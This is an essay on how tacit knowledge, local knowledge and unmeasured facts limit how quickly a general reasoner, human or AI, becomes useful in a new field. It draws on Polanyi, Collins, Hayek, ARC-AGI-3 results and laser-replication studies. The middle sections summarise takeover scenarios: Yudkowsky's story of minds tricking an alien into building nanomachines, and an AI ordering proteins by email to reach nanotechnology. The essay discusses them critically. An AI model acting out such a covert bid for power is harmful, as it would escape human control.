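# Tacit and local knowledge as limits on how fast general intelligence becomes useful in a new field

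## Tacit knowledge, local knowledge and data nobody has yet

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. A baker uses it to feel when dough is ready, and a radiologist uses it to see a tumour in a grey smudge. Local knowledge is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which warehouse has spare stock this week, and it is scattered among the people on the spot. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have written about both since the middle of the twentieth century. Both are relevant to how long a general reasoner takes to become effective in a new field.

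Here, a general reasoner is a person or an AI system that can reason well about many fields, including unfamiliar ones. Examples are a good physicist who moves into biology and a large language model (an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text) that a company gives a laboratory to run. Many people expect very capable AI to gain power in the real world soon after it can outthink humans, whether by running businesses, building weapons or taking over research. They are assuming that a general reasoner needs little time to become useful in a new field.

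The assumption could fail because thinking harder may do little for a newcomer who lacks a skill nobody has written down, a fact only one dock agent knows, or a measurement nobody has made.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. He developed the idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

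Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, retells one of Polanyi's favourite examples, a person driving a nail with a hammer. She watches the nail and steers each stroke by the feel of the hammer in her palm, without attending to that feeling. Polanyi called this focal awareness of the nail and subsidiary awareness of her hand. The two exclude each other, so if she turns her attention to her grip, her stroke becomes clumsy. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gives the example of a pianist who paralyses himself by concentrating on his fingers.

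The difficulty comes from how attention works rather than from a poor vocabulary. In a 1962 article for physicists, Polanyi wrote that people can say what they are attending to, but are unsure or ignorant of the things they merely rely on while attending to something else. To describe the feel of a hammer, a person using it would have to attend to the feel itself, which would then stop guiding her hammering.

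Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, challenged the result in 1956 and accepted it in 1960. The subjects had learned something small but reliable from repeated trials, without instruction, and could not have passed it on to someone else.

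Stating the knowledge does not always help either. A cyclist who leans by an angle α at speed v stays up by steering toward the side of the lean, into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Polanyi gave this rule to show that nobody learns to balance by studying it. One reason, Tsoukas adds, is that the rule leaves out many other particulars that matter on the road and that the cyclist does not know she is using. Polanyi makes the same point with a driving manual. A person who has never seen a car can learn the manual by heart, but must then match its pictures to the actual parts, sit down at the wheel and try. The manual helps, and it helps more as the driver stops paying attention to it.

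Polanyi concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Tsoukas defends this claim with the example of a map, which is useless until its reader works out where on it she is standing. He uses the claim against a popular school of management writing that follows Nonaka and Takeuchi (1995) in treating tacit knowledge as explicit knowledge that has not yet been converted. If that school is right and experts can convert what they know into text, the work has to be done only for the first newcomer, and everyone afterwards can read the result. If they cannot, every newcomer has to practise.

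Knowledge that nobody can put into words can still sometimes be copied. Engineers can copy the weights of a trained AI model, the numbers that store what it has learned, from one machine to a thousand others without anyone stating what the numbers mean. A pianist cannot pass on her skill this way. Polanyi also gives little idea of how long the practice takes, though he remarks that medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. That is a real delay, but much shorter than a career.

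### Three reasons why people leave things unsaid

The sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by watching physicists try to build a new kind of laser, thought Polanyi had treated several kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates them by what stops people from putting the knowledge into words.

Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody took the trouble. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, that it is tacit "for no deep reason". The expert may be keeping a secret, or it may not have occurred to her that the newcomer lacks some fact, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge is what people have trained their bodies to do but can't explain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, as the rules of a language do, and a person acquires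 it by taking part in the community's life.

His own example is riding a bicycle. Balancing takes somatic knowledge, and riding in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because the rider has to understand what other road users will expect and tolerate. Knowledge Problem's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, a blog post about the book, points out that these unspoken conventions vary hugely from one place and time to another. The post also holds that only humans can know them, a claim that driverless cars test directly.

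Collins is more optimistic than Polanyi about making tacit knowledge explicit. He thinks people can in principle do this for both relational and somatic knowledge, and he counts building a machine that does the job as one way of doing it. On his view, the balance rule is useless to human riders because they react too slowly, but a robot with faster reactions might ride by it. The only exception is collective knowledge, which he thinks people can't make explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius may yet explain how social life works.

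*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of the book, argues that Collins has stopped talking about knowledge and started talking about tasks. On this view, a robot that rides by formula proves something about bicycles but nothing about what is going on in the human rider, whose skill is as tacit as it was before. Similarly, a skilled typist slows down when she consciously follows the rules she first learned. Collins dismisses this as a fact about humans, while the critic thinks it is what needs explaining.

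The objection seems right as philosophy, but it matters less for how fast a newcomer becomes useful, since an employer wants the letter typed and does not mind how. If anything, it is a warning that a machine may reach the same result by another route. The years a human apprentice needs are therefore weak evidence of how long a machine will need, and the machine could take more time or less.

Collins argues that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together in one activity. He says a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how much the loaves may vary, because that depends on what customers and the trade accept. It would therefore be a mistake to label a whole field "tacit" without separating the kinds of knowledge within it.

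Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne (2026) apply the scheme to language models in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*. They return to an earlier survey in which Collins sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor that attacked the standard detector design. One respondent granted that it was professionally done, with clear figures and equations that were mostly explained. The physicists still recognised it as fringe work and chose not to study it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the author had little record of achievement, the style was off, and the journal and paper kept citing the same small circle. Collins and Thorne attribute such judgements to years of discussion, most of it spoken, inside a closed group of experts. Language models learn from writing, so by this argument they do poorly where knowledge is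 new and experts have not yet written down what they think of it.

That is a fair account of where the knowledge is, but its location is less of a barrier than it may look. An author's publication record is public, and a model with a search tool can find it. Collins and Thorne imagine an index of self-citation, though they doubt that anyone would know where to set the threshold. They also count emails and text messages between colleagues as a continuation of conversation, and a laboratory could let a model read its mail and listen to its meetings. They write that models "cannot or do not currently" have access to expert talk. The "do not" is well supported, but the "cannot" would need a separate argument.

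### The man on the spot

Friedrich Hayek brought local knowledge into economics while arguing against central planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) complained that people had come to treat scientific knowledge as if it were the only kind. He added "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", of which practically everybody has some that nobody else has. His examples include a shipper who makes a living by finding goods for tramp steamers (cargo ships without a fixed route) that would otherwise travel empty or half-filled, an estate agent who deals entirely in temporary opportunities, and an employee who knows of a machine that stands idle part of the day. Hayek thought such knowledge quite as useful to society as knowing a better technique.

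Local knowledge is a different obstacle from Polanyi's tacit knowledge. The shipper could tell a stranger in one sentence that a ship leaves on Thursday with its hold half empty, and the stranger would need no special training to understand it. But the stranger has to find out which of thousands of people to ask, and has to ask before Thursday.

Collecting such facts centrally does not solve the problem by itself, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality. Hayek observed that the decision often depends on those differences. For example, a table of total shipping capacity does not show which ship has space on a given day.

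In *The Counter-Revolution of Science* (1952), in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 3803* (2022), Hayek added that nobody can acquire a merchant's knowledge "once and for all". The merchant knows current circumstances or, he says, perhaps "a technique of ascertaining those circumstances". These two kinds of knowledge go out of date at different speeds. Knowing that a ship's hold is half empty on Thursday is worthless on Friday, but knowing which agents to telephone, and which of them exaggerate, may be useful for years. A newcomer to shipping needs the technique far more than the current facts, and some of that technique is surely tacit.

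The line between the two sorts of knowledge is blurry. Lynne Kiesling, the economist who writes the Knowledge Problem blog, argues in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* that some of the knowledge markets use does not exist until somebody faces a choice. If asked out of the blue, she probably could not say what she would pay for a can of sparkling water. She finds out only when she has to decide whether to buy one, say for $1.99 at an airport with a free drinking fountain nearby, or for $1.49 after a five-mile walk on a hot day. No survey could have extracted the figure beforehand, since she did not have it, but a seller can learn it by offering cans for sale.

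### Facts nobody has measured

The sparkling water is a small example of a general problem. Some facts that a field needs are not known to anyone, even tacitly, because the event that would reveal them has not happened or nobody has looked. Someone has to give people a new compound and wait to find out what it does to the human liver after two years of daily use, or drill to find out what lies under the riverbed where a bridge is to stand. Neither an apprenticeship nor hiring the best expert in the world will supply these answers.

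Some unmeasured facts can be calculated from theory. When the theory is good, an engineer can calculate the load at which a new beam will fail and be nearly right. A general reasoner that infers more from existing theory needs fewer experiments, and much of the disagreement about fast learning is about how far such inference can replace them.

Some cases fall in between. Collins's laser builders kept one electrical lead short by copying designs that worked, without knowing that its length mattered. Collins calls this tacit knowledge, but his critic replies that it is hard to call it knowledge when apparently nobody had it. For a newcomer, the label matters less than the solution, which was to copy the apparatus closely.

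### A sum for learning time

A simple sum separates the part of learning that faster thought shortens from the part that it does not:

T = nτ/k + c/s

T is the time a learner takes to become effective. A trial is a real-world attempt whose result teaches the learner something, such as a laboratory run, a sale or a drive. The learner needs n trials, each of length τ, and can run k of them at a time. The thinking would take time c at human speed, and the learner thinks s times as fast as a human.

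Suppose a field requires 100 one-day trials, run one after another, and 200 days of thought. Someone who thinks at human speed needs 300 days.

| Learner | Days of trials | Days of thinking | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 100 trials in sequence | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Thinks 100 times faster | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| Thinks 100 times faster and needs only 10 trials | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Thinks 100 times faster and runs 10 trials at a time | 10 | 2 | 12 |

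Speeding up thought a hundredfold makes the learner about three times as fast. Further speed-ups would add little, because the total would still be 100 days even if thought took no time at all. Cutting the number of trials to a tenth, or running ten at once, then makes learning more than eight times faster. So once thinking is fast, disagreements about how quickly AI would master a new field are mostly about n, τ and k.

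The sum is crude, and its simplifications can make the estimate too high or too low. It treats k as a free choice, but a learner can run ten trials at once only if it can design all ten before seeing any results. If each experiment depends on the last, k is 1 however many laboratories are available. Nor can k usefully exceed n, so the trials always take at least τ. For example, testing the effects of taking a drug for two years takes at least two years, even if a thousand patients take it at the same time.

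On the other hand, the calculation holds n and c fixed, but a fast thinker would change them. Suppose ten times as much thought, or 2,000 days at human speed, let the learner choose its trials so well that 10 were enough. A human would then take 2,010 days instead of 300, but a reasoner a hundred times as fast would take 30 days instead of 102, with 10 days of trials and 20 of thought. Human experts have had no reason to cut trials that far, so the number they used may be a poor guide to the number needed. The calculation doesn't show whether extra thought can replace trials at anything like this rate, which depends on the field.

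Each obstacle affects a different part of the sum. A newcomer can spend months on failed attempts for lack of a relational secret that one conversation would have supplied, so n depends heavily on whether anybody thinks to mention it. Somatic skill needs many trials, but each may last only seconds. A community's conventions may take a long time to absorb, because the learner has to wait for other people to react. With local knowledge, n never stops growing, because the facts go out of date. A newcomer who questions 100 shippers at one a day ends up with some news that is more than three months old, while one who can question them all on the same morning is up to date. This makes k matter more for an AI system, which can run as many copies as its owner will pay for, than for a human being.

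For facts that nobody has measured, τ is often set by the thing under study, such as a liver or a riverbed. Collins and Thorne describe some sciences, including molecular biology, in which consensus about methods is so strong that progress consists of solving large numbers of set puzzles, and only time and resources limit the work. They see no reason why machines should not contribute to these sciences. A newcomer to such a field has few unspoken disagreements left to learn about, and almost all of the remaining delay comes from nτ/k.

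Few records of real learners report n, τ and k directly, but four simpler questions apply to almost any case, whether the newcomer is a physicist with a half-built laser or an AI system running a laboratory. What was missing? Did a person, a community, a piece of apparatus or nobody hold it? How did the newcomer get it? How long did that take? The last question needs the most care, because calendar time includes waiting for money, parts and permission, and because there is no figure for newcomers who gave up.

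## How far reasoning can go with little evidence

The number of trials a newcomer needs depends partly on how much it can infer from each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that humans infer only a tiny fraction of what they could.

### A message in the stars

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one star each second, and each grows brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. Physicists record the changes as ones and zeros. After five hours they see that the sequence roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, as it would if someone were sending a picture row by row. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

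The physicists think about the picture for ten years and are left with two theories. One is that the picture is a flat image of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it records a cellular automaton, a simple program in which each cell of a grid changes according to its neighbours. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show bright students the first 32 rows and check how well the students' ideas predict the other 224. When a second picture starts to arrive, its first 128 bits, about two minutes of flickering, rule out the automaton theory. A third picture, ten years later, shows how the objects accelerate, and the physicists must heavily revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the later ones look as expected.

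The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright. Humanity works out their psychology, gets access to their internet, reads a few of their physics papers and tricks one of them into mixing some vials that arrive by post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, and the whole process takes three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky starts by granting that a given amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it. On average, a yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so a reasoner needs at least 20 such observations to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones. But this number grows very slowly as hypotheses are added, and 40 observations would be enough for a trillion. By comparison, an uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels holds more than seven million bits.

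Yudkowsky also argues that people come nowhere near this limit. He compares them with Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal in which a reasoner considers every hypothesis that a computer could run, gives the shorter ones more weight, and adjusts all the weights after each observation. No real machine can do this, but it gives a measure of how much information the data contain. He concludes that, because the laws of physics are not very complicated, a reasoner closer to the ideal would need very little evidence to find them. He wrote that a "Bayesian superintelligence, hooked up to a webcam, would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by "the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". (A Bayesian reasoner updates its beliefs by the rules of probability.) He allowed that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, was "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" by then,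 though it would be under direct consideration.

The limit is real, and people surely waste evidence. The weak step is inferring the number of bits about the laws of physics from the number of bits in a picture. Yudkowsky himself says that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit carries no information about something it isn't correlated with.

### What the apple can show

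Suppose the webcam takes frames at equal intervals Δt, and the apple is at heights x₀, x₁ and x₂ in the first three. Then its acceleration is

a = (x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀)/Δt²

so three frames give the reasoner one number about the apple's fall. They do not show whether the acceleration changes on the way down, since that would take a fourth frame. They also do not show what causes it.

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal grants that the first picture of the world rules out a huge number of possible worlds, and that two or three more could reveal solid objects moving in three dimensions. After that, the amount learned from each new picture falls quickly. Once twenty frames have shown a constant acceleration, the twenty-first adds almost no new information.

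Even Newton's theory is hard to infer from a webcam, because the interesting part of it is that masses attract each other, and two apples on the screen fall side by side without appearing to draw together. The pull between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is less than three trillionths of a newton. By titotal's figure of 0.02 newtons, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A simpler explanation is that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

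Einstein's path to general relativity began with the thought that a person in a closed box, such as a spaceship, cannot tell gravity from acceleration. So a very good reasoner might come up with the theory while looking at an apple, but it would still need a reason to believe the theory.

Bayes' rule says how far evidence should move the odds between two theories:

odds after = odds before × P(frames | relativity) / P(frames | Newton)

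If both theories predict the same frames to within the camera's precision, the fraction on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. General relativity corrects Newton's theory by an amount of order GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass, r is its radius and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's surface, that is about 7 parts in 10 billion.

Now suppose that the frames give the apple's acceleration to one part in a thousand, which would be good for a webcam. Averaging N independent measurements shrinks a random error by a factor of √N. To get the error down to the size of the correction, the reasoner needs

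N = (10⁻³ / 7×10⁻¹⁰)² ≈ 2×10¹²

or about two trillion measurements. A webcam that made 30 of them a second would need more than 2,000 years.

Even that estimate is optimistic. Averaging would not remove the effect of a draught that always blows the same way. And after the 2,000 years, the reasoner would know the apple's acceleration to nine or ten digits, but Newton's theory could match that value by assuming a very slightly heavier Earth. To tell the theories apart, the reasoner would need an equally precise value for the Earth's mass from some other source.

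Some readers of titotal's post defended Yudkowsky. One commenter argued that if the frames fit both theories equally well, they are no more evidence for Newton than for Einstein, and that only human habit makes Newton the default. The commenter added that the equations of general relativity are short when written down, and that a superintelligence might find them more natural. titotal answered that Newton's law has fewer symbols and is much easier to simulate. The commenter replied that a theory can be simple to state but hard to compute, and that Solomonoff's ideal rewards theories that are simple to state.

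The commenter seems right about what the ideal rewards, but that point undermines most of Yudkowsky's conclusion. If general relativity is on the reasoner's list, it is there for mathematical reasons, and seeing the apple did not raise its rank. The list would also contain a vast number of short, false theories that fit the frames just as well. Another commenter suggested that real apples and grass could not exist without the physics that makes chemistry possible, so a deep enough thinker could infer that physics from the existence of apples. titotal gave a good answer, which is that the two pictures in the post were computer graphics, drawn by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

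### Choosing where to look

The general argument is stronger than the example. A good reasoner cannot extract information from data that lack it, but it can recognize which data contain it.

At the surface of the Sun the same correction, GM/rc², is about 2 parts in a million, some 3,000 times as large as on Earth. By the calculation above, measurements accurate to one part in a thousand would have to be repeated about 200,000 times there to detect it, instead of two trillion. Einstein calculated that starlight grazing the Sun should bend by 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree, and astronomers photographed the bending during an eclipse. The effect is easier still to detect in Mercury's orbit, which drifts from Newton's prediction by a small amount each time round. The drift adds up to about 43 arcseconds a century (titotal gives 38), so astronomers can detect it by observing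 for longer instead of averaging many repeated measurements.

Astronomers had known about Mercury's drift since the middle of the nineteenth century, and for over fifty years they had no good explanation. Some looked for an undiscovered planet. The evidence was already in print, but no one had seen what it meant. A better reasoner could have avoided that delay without any new measurements, and there may be many more such cases in the scientific literature today. This is probably the strongest reason to take Yudkowsky seriously. As titotal also concedes, an AI system that enters a new field will start with the existing literature rather than three frames of video.

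Good reasoning also cuts the number of new trials. Suppose that one of a thousand parts in a machine is faulty. A technician who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. One who can design each test to rule out half of the remaining parts will need about ten. Better reasoning can't reduce the number much further, because the same halving limit applies. How often this method works depends on the field. An engineer can test half a circuit at once, but a chemist who wants to know which of a thousand compounds harms the liver may have no test that covers 500 of them together, and would then have to guess which ones to try first.

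### Experiments take their own time

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made a different argument against this idea in *Thinkism* (2008). He was criticizing the idea of the Singularity, the hypothetical moment when self-improving machines make technology advance faster than people can follow. Kelly quotes a scenario in which a new AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins by email from a dozen laboratories and has working nanotechnology in two days. Yudkowsky's story ends in much the same way. Kelly argues that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

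Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody will find out how cells age just by thinking, because the data do not exist yet. The experiments that would produce them take days, months or years, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Similarly, he argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation can run fast, but someone still has to check it against living cells, which takes as long as the cells' own processes do.

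Kelly is right that thinking does not shorten an experiment, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also lists the speed of the outside world as a limit on intelligence. But Yudkowsky can be right too, because Kelly is talking about τ, the length of a trial in the learning-time formula, while Yudkowsky is talking about n, the number of trials.

Kelly writes as though the number of experiments were fixed, but gives no argument for that. His protein example is also mostly out of date. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. It takes minutes or hours, where laboratory work can take months. But AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand shapes that laboratories had measured since the 1970s, so its speed depended on decades of earlier experiments.

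The humans in *That Alien Message* also rely on existing experiments. They deduce the aliens' basic physics from pictures, but before they build anything, they read the aliens' scientific papers and use the results of experiments the aliens had already done. The vials then work the first time, after a century of work on the aliens' version of protein folding and some engineering in simulation. Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree most about this step, and a fictional story can't settle the disagreement.

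### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) directly measures how many trials an AI system needs in a simple but unfamiliar setting, using computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and the designers tried to make them unlike existing games. Later levels build on what the player worked out in earlier ones.

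The score counts only moves, so the player can think for as long as it likes without penalty. If a typical good human player finishes a level in h moves and the AI takes a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level. An AI that takes 100 moves where the human took 10 gets 1%. The foundation caps the score an AI can get for using fewer moves than the human, and gives later levels more weight. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. When it says that humans solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people solved each one.

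Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen very fast. In March 2026 the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to figures the foundation revised in April. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for a newer Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's new model in the standard setup, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies.

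The same report gives a second figure for Astra, 99.9%, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes to a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and the software compresses long histories. Many outlets, including TNW, reported the 99.9% alongside the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was tested in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

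ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it moves:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, scores rose with reasoning effort from low upward, and the run at maximum effort cost $26,098, against $48,090 at medium, which suggests that more reasoning reduced the need for trials. But the model scored better with no reasoning than with a little, and in the Provider Adapter the effort setting hardly mattered. Memory seems to have mattered more than effort. A model that loses its reasoning after every move probably has to use more moves rediscovering what it had already learned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled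 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for Sol in July, after the company switched on the same two features.

With its memory intact, Astra learned from fewer trials than people did. At maximum effort it used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games, but says it did not. Once a leading model works out how a game works, it generally needs about as many moves as a person.

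There are two reasons for caution. The people had no notepads, whereas Astra kept precise notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. Practice on similar games could also have helped Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation believes such practice helped models on its two earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right number codes for the colours in one of them although the prompt had not mentioned the codes. The foundation keeps the scored games secret and makes them different from the public ones, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

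It is also unclear how much the low scores of early 2026 reflected learning ability. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, rebuilt five of the public ARC games with short strings of characters instead of coloured grids. In this form, the human advantage in number of moves did not appear. The copies were inexact because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and five games is a small sample. Still, part of the human lead on the original games probably came from seeing the board well.

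The larger limitation is the games themselves. Every move immediately produces a result on the screen, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Nothing changes while the player thinks. A wrong move wastes one move or, at worst, forces the player to start over. Because the designers wanted games that people could finish in about 20 minutes, every game is sure to contain enough evidence to solve it.

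In most work, feedback is slower, more expensive or less visible than in the ARC games. A new drug can take years to show results, and the builders of a bridge cannot put up ten and keep the one that stands. A shopkeeper who raises her prices sees the customers who come in and complain, but never the ones who walk past. The ARC games do not test how well a reasoner copes with these conditions, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. They do show that, where feedback is quick, free and visible, an AI system can now match or beat ordinary people at learning from few trials, which it could not do six months earlier.

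### Where reasoning nearly suffices

Mathematics is the clearest example of a serious field with feedback of this kind. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by a small set of fixed rules. A program then checks the steps, usually within seconds or minutes, and reports the first one that does not follow. Failed attempts harm nobody and use up no materials, and the learner can make as many as its computers allow. The learner doesn't need to collect physical evidence, because theorems follow from the axioms.

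AI systems have accordingly gone further in mathematics than in almost any other field. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. According to the conjecture, any network of points joined by lines has a set of loops such that every line lies on exactly two of them, provided that no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network. This is the company's own claim, but it is unusually easy for outsiders to test because anyone with the proof can check it. The same model scored 7.8% on games that members of the public finish in a few minutes, and OpenAI wrote that the result puzzled the company.

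The ARC Prize Foundation's explanation fits both results. It argues that current AI systems can automate any domain where the underlying model already has enough knowledge and gets exact feedback on whether its answers are correct. It calls these "verifiable domains". It also describes drug discovery as highly automatable because it is mechanistic. That seems plausible for finding promising molecules, but much less so for learning what they do to patients, where getting exact feedback is the slow part.

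Even in mathematics, reasoning alone is not quite enough. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement as written, but someone still has to check that this statement is what the mathematicians meant. A badly translated conjecture can be easy to prove and worthless. Mathematicians also have to judge which theorems are worth proving. They learn this largely from one another by working in the field, and a proof checker cannot test whether a newcomer has learned it.

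## Copying a laser and a sapphire measurement from published papers

A physicist who builds a laser from a published description soon finds out whether it works, but if it doesn't, many details could be at fault, and there is no equivalent of a proof checker to identify the first mistake. Harry Collins twice studied physicists trying to reproduce published work. One set of laboratories was copying a new kind of laser around 1970, and the other was trying to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire in the late 1990s. All of them knew the relevant physics, so their difficulties show what a capable newcomer could not get from the published papers.

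### Seven laboratories and one laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how British physicists learned to build the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser (TEA laser). A gas laser needs an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas, but at high pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc. In early 1970, when nobody else had made such a laser work above about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls Origin announced one that ran at full atmospheric pressure. Its physicists kept the voltage manageable by sending the current across the tube instead of along it, and they prevented arcs by making each pulse too short for one to form.

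The laser was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He asked each for the names of others, then checked for any he had missed by sending a questionnaire to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. He found no others. He later interviewed the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

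Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between the two laboratories. Four of the twelve transfers of information that he traced involved someone who stayed for a long period, such as a student or a visiting fellow. One visit was often not enough, and a team whose laser didn't work would telephone or travel again.

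### What the papers left out

Part of the explanation is that the physicists withheld information. A member of Origin told Collins that an article contains enough to show that its writers have done the work, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Laboratories that competed for grants rarely refused visitors, but they answered only the questions they were asked. This kept information from visitors, who did not know what to ask.

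In other cases the experts did not know what mattered either. A scientist at Origin realized that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant. (Inductance is a circuit's opposition to a change in current.) He noticed only because of his previous experience. Another builder had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. One British group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run, and gave up.

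Laser builders similarly copied a short electrical lead without understanding it. The lead joins the laser's capacitor, which stores the charge, to its top electrode. When a capacitor C discharges through an inductance L, the pulse's duration is proportional to √(LC). A longer lead has a higher inductance, so it stretches the pulse and gives an arc time to form. A circuit diagram shows the lead as a line but doesn't show how long the lead should be. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that physicists who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. Those who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

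The most expensive mistake Collins describes came from too much theory. One design needed specially curved electrodes, and the laboratory that had developed it passed on a set of equations for the curve, along with the impression that the shape had to be very exact. A British laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The struggling laboratory only needed to be told that the shape did not have to be exact. Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

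The knowledge also did not pass through intermediaries. Respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and every laboratory that successfully taught another had a working one. Collins concluded that a source was part of a small scientific culture, not just a carrier of information. A less ambitious explanation is that only someone who has made the laser work can answer unexpected questions.

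### Could they have done without the visits?

The laser study shows that the papers available in the early 1970s were not enough to build a laser from, but it leaves open whether a more detailed paper could be. Collins says the early articles were mainly claims to have been first. He mentions a later article with scale drawings, electrode coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers, from which an American university was trying to build a laser. The university's physicists began by telephoning the article's writers to check that the stated tolerances were correct. Collins's paper appeared before he could report whether they succeeded.

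He also accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading about it. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version, which suggests that able people can work out a lot on their own, though both had missed the simpler design.

A better reasoner might have worked out on paper what was wrong with the lead wire. The formula for the pulse is in undergraduate textbooks, and anybody who knew that the pulse had to be short could have asked what might lengthen it. Collins and Thorne think the inventor of the capacitor frame was probably thinking about inductance. The electrodes would have been harder, because no formula gives the amount of error a poorly understood discharge will tolerate. But a reasoner who doubted the tolerances could have tried a rough pair first, which would have taken an afternoon's filing.

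### The crystal that rang for an hour

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2001, describes a harder case. Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, kept ringing for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists measure this with the quality factor, or Q:

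Q = πft

Here f is the frequency of the vibration and t is the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. The small crystals in these experiments vibrated around 40,000 times a second. The Moscow team claimed a Q of up to 4×10⁸, which corresponds to a t of about 53 minutes. Until the summer of 1999, the highest Q anyone had measured outside Moscow State was about 5×10⁷, which corresponds to a t of less than seven minutes.

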